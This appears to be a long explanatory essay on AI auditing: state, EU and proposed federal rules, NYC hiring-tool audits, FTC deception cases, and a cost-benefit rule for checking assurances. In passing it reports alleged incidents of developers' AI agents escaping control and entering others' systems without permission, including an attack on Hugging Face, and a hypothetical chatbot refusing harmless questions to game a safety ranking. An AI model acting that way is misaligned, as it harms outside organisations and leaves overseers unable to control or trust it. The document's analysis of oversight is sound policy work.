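The California, New York and Illinois laws impose mostly the same duties on developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each model, and send officials risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

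A framework published under such a law is better evidence than a voluntary one, because a developer that breaks it risks a fine. The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois exempts only statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore be liable for a false statement based on a careless test, even if it sincerely believed the results.

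Developers must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A company can truthfully report that none did, but customers then know this instead of having to guess from its silence.

California and New York do not require anyone to check the rest of what developers say. Akerman, a law firm, describes this kind of transparency rule as "buyer beware". Advocates pushed for mandatory audits in both states, but neither law includes them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says that neither state requires independent audits. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first reaches a certain size, but the two specialist accounts are more likely to be right.

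### Self-assessment and the European code

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and education. For most of them, the maker will have to check its own system against the law's requirements and sign a declaration that the system complies. These duties have not yet begun because EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026.

European medical-device law usually requires a notified body, a government-authorised certifier, to review software that guides diagnosis or treatment. A sepsis score sold in Europe would normally face this outside check, while a hiring tool would not. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

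The act treats general-purpose models separately. Developers of the most capable ones must test them and reduce any "systemic" risks, but the act does not require outside testers. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, and its signatories promise to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They may skip the outside evaluation in two situations:

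- The new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full risk assessment.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for developers that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work. The exception for similar models is more worrying, because the developer makes the comparison itself. A company can therefore avoid an outside check by giving an assurance that the model doesn't need one. The European Commission can challenge that assurance only if it notices the problem.

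### Audits that companies may choose

California's newest AI laws mainly regulate auditors, though reports such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* can give the impression that the state now audits AI companies. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and designate those that qualify. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, states that no company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary.

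A company might still want an audit to help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The 2025 version of the bill offered civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Immunity would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to a company with an unsafe model. Under the final law, a court can consider how good the audit was, and an audit could count against a company that ignored its findings.

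AB 1405, signed the same day, sets rules for anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws. From 2029, these auditors must register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit where a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the company within the past 12 months. These rules don't address auditors who hope to work for the company next, a problem that the one-year wait for senior bank examiners is meant to address.

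Newsom then brought several deadlines forward to 2027. He also asked for expert recommendations by November 16 on stronger measures, including placing verification organisations inside AI companies.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is a weaker guarantee of independence than SB 813. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this voluntary agreement, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators to assess them, and a board committee to oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess companies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different checks. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real. California's rules at least require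 a designated auditor to be free of the company's control and forbid payment that depends on the result.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The bill, SB 315, passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

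- **Independence.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
- **Skill.** The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- **Access.** The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read the material on site, and may restrict note-taking.
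- **Findings.** The report covers whether the company has "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls.
- **Publication.** The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

This gives auditors a legal right to evidence that METR has had to negotiate for. But the auditors check whether the company has done what the act requires, which is mainly to write a framework, publish it and follow it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The same is true of the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed.

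Illinois also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. A company can't reduce the fee after a bad report, but it can hire someone else the following year. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is a serious weakness, especially since the act does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. It is also unclear whether a commercial partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would count as a financial interest.

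Another weakness is that the company makes the redactions. It must explain them as far as secrecy allows, but the act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to object in public. METR has that right at Anthropic. The attorney general can request only a redacted copy of the report, so the state could struggle to tell whether a company had hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

A company that skips its first audit can be fined at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues think a moderately thorough audit would cost. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Wilson Sonsini notes that the act rules out private lawsuits, so only the attorney general can seek the fine. Bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

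#### The proposed federal law

Congress could replace all three state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would make developers with revenue above $500 million undergo audits twice a year. A federal body would license the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

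Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23. The bill still includes independent audits (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In mid-September it was awaiting a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November, with a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Until Congress passes it, no federal law requires these audits. Illinois would allow developers to follow a federal law in place of its own act, provided the federal audits are at least as strict.

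### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some AI systems since 2023. It applies to operators, specifically employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates. They must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.70 (28/40). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool.

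For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be ignoring it. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell compliance from a violation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also concludes that the law's scope seems too narrow to have changed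 employers' behaviour much.

The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Most candidates have no way to know that a tool rejected them, and about three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

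Small fines can add up. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe nearly $550,000. The bigger problems are that an employer that expects nobody to look has little reason to fear this penalty, and that publishing a low impact ratio could help a rejected candidate sue.

The Illinois act avoids part of this problem, because training compute and revenue are much easier to establish than how heavily an employer relies on a score. The law still depends on someone in state government reading the reports and asking questions.

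### Inspection by the state

The European Commission can choose who checks a general-purpose model. Its AI Office may demand documents from the developer and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model through the usual interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

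This removes the incentive for an auditor to please a client. But the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use that power. It also has to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they would inspect. For most models, the developer's own report will probably remain the main evidence, with the threat of inspection discouraging developers from leaving things out.

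### Penalties for false assurances

Courts and consumer regulators can punish false assurances even where no law requires an audit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a factual claim about a product as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for making it. A company can therefore break the law by advertising an accuracy figure it never tested, even without meaning to mislead anyone. The FTC has applied this approach to several AI companies:

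- **DoNotPay** advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had not tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000.
- **Evolv Technologies** sold AI security scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Under the settlement, some schools could cancel their contracts.
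- **Workado** advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that its accuracy on general text was 53%, barely better than tossing a coin.

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The cases concerned products whose performance outsiders could measure, and a claim of "rigorous" safety testing is harder to disprove. The deterrent is also weak if companies rarely face a case. A firm that saw a one in 20 chance of paying $193,000 would expect to lose less than $10,000 on average, which many would accept for a profitable exaggeration.

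#### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing whether similar law applies to a developer's statements about how it builds and tests its models. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

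California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Under its Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The nuisance claim could succeed even if everything OpenAI told the public was true.

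OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them.

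Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how violations are counted. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Counting each incident as one violation would give at most $200,000 per defendant. California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a violation, which would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant if a million people were misled.

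Those incidents also show a drawback of relying on lawsuits. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published research on how hard its models are to supervise. If a company's own disclosures become the main evidence against it, other companies may investigate less or write less down. Mandatory incident reports and audits reduce this problem because staying silent would also break the law.

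### Should audits be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that voluntary ones miss the companies that most need checking, because a careless developer can refuse an audit or narrow its terms and cite trade secrets as the reason. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework". A mandate also protects careful companies from rivals that save money by skipping audits.

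The best argument for voluntary schemes is that a law can only require what legislators can define, and nobody has settled how to audit advanced AI. A mandate might produce annual reports on whether companies have the right documents, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Anthropic's voluntary agreement lets METR investigate the risks themselves and publish without permission, which is more than Illinois law guarantees auditors. A sudden requirement could also give the work to whichever firms were available. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

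Illinois partly addresses the objection about capacity by delaying its audit requirement until 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState. A mandate also doesn't have to replace voluntary work, since a company can comply with the law and still give an evaluator like METR much wider access.

Making audits mandatory is not enough, however. Gujarat also required audits of its plants, and many of the readings were false. New York City required employers to publish audits, and hardly any did. Illinois would get more from its law if state officials assigned the auditors, or paid a second team to recheck a sample of each audit. The act already charges large developers for the cost of administering it, so legislators could extend that fee to cover the rechecks.

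## When is it reasonable to accept an assurance unchecked?

Even an audited company makes many statements that no auditor tests. People likewise take most of what they know on trust, and some philosophers argue that this is often more rational than trying to check it.

### Deferring to people who know more

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could investigate any one of these beliefs but not all of them, and some may be beyond him. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he doubts he could ever follow the case for relativity.

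John Hardwig argues in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that if someone has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, that person has good reason to believe it too, even without understanding the expert's reasons. People who insisted on judging everything themselves would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". He concludes that it can be irrational to think for oneself.

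Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. The physicists then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Reviewing a vendor's training data before using its sepsis score would leave a doctor little time for patients. But Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer when an expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. A vendor describing its own product has such an interest, so his argument supports deferring to disinterested experts much more than to vendors. He would still want a doctor who does not defer to the vendor to consult another expert rather than rely on her own impression of the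 score.

Hardwig also observes that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". A hospital can use the same two considerations to decide when to check a vendor's claim.

### Who checks the checker?

Hardwig notes that a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist has only extended their reliance on experts. Similarly, a hospital that hires an auditor because it distrusts a vendor must then trust the auditor or hire someone to check the auditor, and so on without end.

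O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, taken from her BBC Reith Lectures, accepts that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. She thinks people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. More public information does not solve the problem either. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that transparency about government algorithms and explanations of their decisions create problematic dependence, although they are supposed to empower individuals.

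The regress shows that checks cannot eliminate the need for trust, but they may still make mistakes much less likely, partly because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each of three auditors misses 20% of unsafe systems. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same unsafe system only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a fault that none of them tests for, all three will miss about 10% of unsafe systems. Hiring more auditors with the same blind spot would barely reduce that figure. O'Neill similarly notes that news becomes no more credible when people read it in extra newspapers.

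A checker can also be fallible, as long as it is better placed than the claimant to catch the errors that matter. A hospital may know far less than the vendor about how a score works, but it knows its own patients and has less to gain from a good result. Independence alone is not enough, though, because an outside evaluator with two weeks and black-box access may be less likely than the company's own safety team to find a subtle fault.

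The chain of experts can also end in something that anyone can observe. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* describes a proposal by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Most people cannot judge theoretical physicists, but they can see that bridges stay up, which is a reason to trust engineers. Engineers can judge materials scientists, who can judge applied physicists, and so on up to theoretical physicists. Similarly, if an auditor's accuracy figures for ten products matched a hospital's later counts, the hospital would have reason to believe the auditor about an eleventh.

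The absence of a catastrophe so far is a poor reason to accept an assurance that a model will not contribute to one. There would also have been no catastrophe if the model were unsafe but nobody had yet misused it.

### How checks can make conduct worse

O'Neill also argues that accountability can damage the work it is meant to improve. In the British public services she described, officials judged institutions by targets and league tables, and often chose measures because they were easy to collect. A hospital could shorten its waiting list by concentrating on certain procedures, even if patients needed others more urgently, and a school could enter pupils for easier exams. Doctors complained that record-keeping took time away from listening to patients.

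If a regulator ranked chatbots by how many dangerous medical questions they refused, a developer could improve its ranking by making its model refuse harmless questions too. Publishing more may not help. O'Neill warns that people may give evasive or bland accounts when they know their words will become public.

O'Neill's general evidence is weaker than her examples. She notes that reported mistrust grew as accountability increased, but she also argues that polls are a poor measure of whether trust has fallen, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want operations. The pollution audits in Gujarat are better evidence that the design of a check matters, because auditors reported much more honestly once the design changed.

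O'Neill favors checks that provide "intelligent accountability", in which people explain their successes and failures to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. An embedded evaluator who can investigate unexpected problems comes closer to this than an auditor who works from a list of required documents.

Nguyen thinks the damage can go further. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders cannot assess, and some of those reasons are hard to put into words. A skilled paediatrician, for example, may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention. If experts have to justify themselves to non-experts, Nguyen expects three kinds of distortion:

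- **Deception:** they invent acceptable reasons for what they were going to do anyway.
- **Limitation:** they avoid actions that they cannot justify publicly.
- **Guidance:** they adopt the public measure as their own goal.

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied an American government report that rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing.

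Similarly, an AI company's safety researcher may have good reason to worry about a model that has passed every published test, but if the company must justify each delay with a test result, she has no result to offer. Experienced people's intuitions can also be wrong, as they were about the Nimrod aircraft. Nguyen accepts this and notes that sometimes only simple numbers expose a bias that experts have mistaken for good judgement.

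His objection applies mainly to transparency to the public. He thinks oversight by other experts does less harm, though the public has less reason to trust overseers who are close to the people they oversee. He also thinks transparency is easier to justify when failure would be very serious or when the experts' knowledge does not cover the whole decision. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its developers understood machine learning but had no special expertise in fairness. AI developers likewise have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear.

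Nguyen recommends occasional checks over constant surveillance, which leaves open how to choose the occasions.

### A rule for deciding when to check

A check is worth making when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost plus the benefit lost to false alarms. Suppose a vendor's assurance leaves a hospital 81% sure that a system is safe, as in the earlier example (81.3% before rounding). A safe system would be worth $200,000 to the hospital. For $50,000, the hospital can run a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems but wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. It will not use a system that fails the test.

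value of the test = (chance of an unsafe system × share of unsafe systems caught × loss) − (chance of a safe system × share of safe systems failed × benefit)

The table applies this formula to two possible losses, with rounded figures.

| | An unsafe system costs $500,000 | An unsafe system costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $74,700 | $29,900 |
| Benefit lost to false alarms | $8,100 | $8,100 |
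| Value of the test | $66,600 | $21,700 |
| Cost of the test | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Better choice | Test the system | Accept the assurance |

The hospital should therefore test the system if an unsafe one would cost more than about $389,000, and otherwise accept the vendor's word.

This calculation assumes that the hospital would otherwise use the system untested. If the loss would be more than about $871,000, refusing an untested system is better than accepting it. The test is still worth buying at that point, because a pass would let the hospital use the system. Above about $2.8 million, the test is no longer worth buying, because it passes a fifth of unsafe systems. The hospital should then find a better test or do without the system.

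The scientists Hardwig describes repeat an experiment only if it is both important and suspicious. The formula multiplies the loss by the chance that the system is unsafe, so a large enough loss can justify a check even when nothing seems wrong. A hospital that is 98% sure a system is safe should still buy the test if an unsafe system would cost it more than about $3.7 million.

### Delay, leaks and false comfort

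The time a test takes also reduces its value. Suppose the hospital plans to use the system for a year, with any benefit or harm spread evenly over that time, and the test takes three months. If the hospital waits for the result before using the system, the value of the test in the $500,000 case falls from $66,600 to about $32,600, so it is no longer worth buying. If the hospital uses the system during the test, the value is about $49,900, almost exactly the price.

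It can be right to accept an assurance unchecked, even when the stakes are high, if checking it would cause a harmful delay. Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that an update closes a security hole that criminals are already exploiting, and the hospital cannot disconnect the system. Testing the update would take two weeks, during which there is a 10% chance of an attack costing $5 million, so waiting has an expected cost of $500,000. If there is a 19% chance that the update is unsafe and would cost the hospital $500,000, installing it immediately has an expected cost of about $95,000.

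**Leaks** can also make a test not worth running. If a test carried a 1% chance of exposing secrets worth $2 million, that risk would add $20,000 to its expected cost, bringing the total to $70,000, which is more than the test is worth in the $500,000 case. The developer would usually bear the loss from a leak, while the hospital and its patients would bear the harm from an unsafe system. The developer and the hospital could therefore disagree about a test even if both were honest about its risks.

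A passed test may also make staff less watchful. Suppose an unsafe system that had passed would therefore do $1 million of damage instead of $500,000. The test would then be worth about $47,900, slightly less than its price. If a lenient auditor caught only 40% of unsafe systems and wrongly failed 2.5% of safe ones, the hospital would be about $22,700 worse off on average than with no audit, even if the audit were free.

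### Reversible harm, third parties and shared checks

A hospital has less reason to test a system if it can stop the harm early. If it would switch the system off after losing $200,000 instead of $500,000, it should accept the assurance. But staff have to notice the failure first, and they may not notice a missed sepsis case. Some harm, such as a death, is irreversible however quickly the hospital reacts. Starting with a single ward limits the damage while staff learn how the system behaves.

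Checks are more valuable when third parties could be harmed. Suppose an unsafe system would cost the hospital $200,000 and its patients another $300,000. The hospital would skip the test if it counted only its own loss, but would buy it if it also counted its patients' losses. It should count patients' benefits as well. If a safe system were worth $200,000 to the hospital and $300,000 to patients, false alarms would be more costly and the test would be worth about $54,400, slightly more than its price.

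Sharing a check can make it worthwhile even when no single user could justify paying for it. In the $200,000 case, the test is worth $21,700 to one hospital, but about $65,200 to three hospitals using the same system. To a hundred, it would be worth about $2.2 million, and they could reasonably pay up to $1.6 million more for a perfect test. This is a strong argument for auditing widely used AI models thoroughly. However, each hospital may wait for another to pay.

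If an unsafe system passes a shared test, all hundred hospitals may use it. A second, different test would reduce the share of unsafe systems that pass from 20% to 4%, provided the two tests' errors were unrelated. A shared test also covers only what the hospitals have in common, so each would still need to check whether the system works with its own patients and equipment.

### Users, operators and regulators

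An **individual user** can often check a single answer quickly. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and the user can catch 80% of the errors by spending ten minutes, worth $5, looking things up. If checking raises no false alarms, the user should check whenever a wrong answer would cost more than $125. That usually means checking the dose of a drug but not the release date of a film.

A chatbot user would waste time looking for very rare failures or trying to discover how the company trained its model. The user can reasonably accept the company's assurance for everyday tasks, but this does not make it strong evidence. For a task where a rare failure would be disastrous, the user should look for an independent check or avoid relying on the chatbot.

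An **operator**, such as a hospital, has more to lose and can learn more from a test. It should count harm to patients, who usually have no say in whether the hospital uses the system. It can save money by relying on a good shared audit of the underlying model and spending its own budget on local questions, such as whether a score works for transplant patients. It should repeat the calculation when the vendor changes the model or the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment.

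A regulator should add up the harms and benefits to everyone a system affects, so it will often have reason to check a system that each user could sensibly accept unchecked. But it cannot test everything, and a false alarm could block a safe system and deprive every user of its benefits. The regulator could focus on the systems where a test would prevent the most harm for its cost, and test a random sample of the others.

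Random checks can be worthwhile even if they catch few unsafe systems, because developers may take more care when they might be checked. If a regulator tested one system in five with the $50,000 test, it would spend an average of $10,000 per system. Suppose the checks led developers to reduce the share of unsafe systems from 18.7% to 15%. In the $500,000 case, that would save about $18,400 per system, not counting the savings from any unsafe systems the tests caught.

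The rule is least reliable for catastrophic risks, because nobody has a long record for estimating how likely they are or how well a test would detect them. Much of the available information comes from the developers, so a regulator that skipped a check because of a company's own estimate would be relying on another unchecked assurance.
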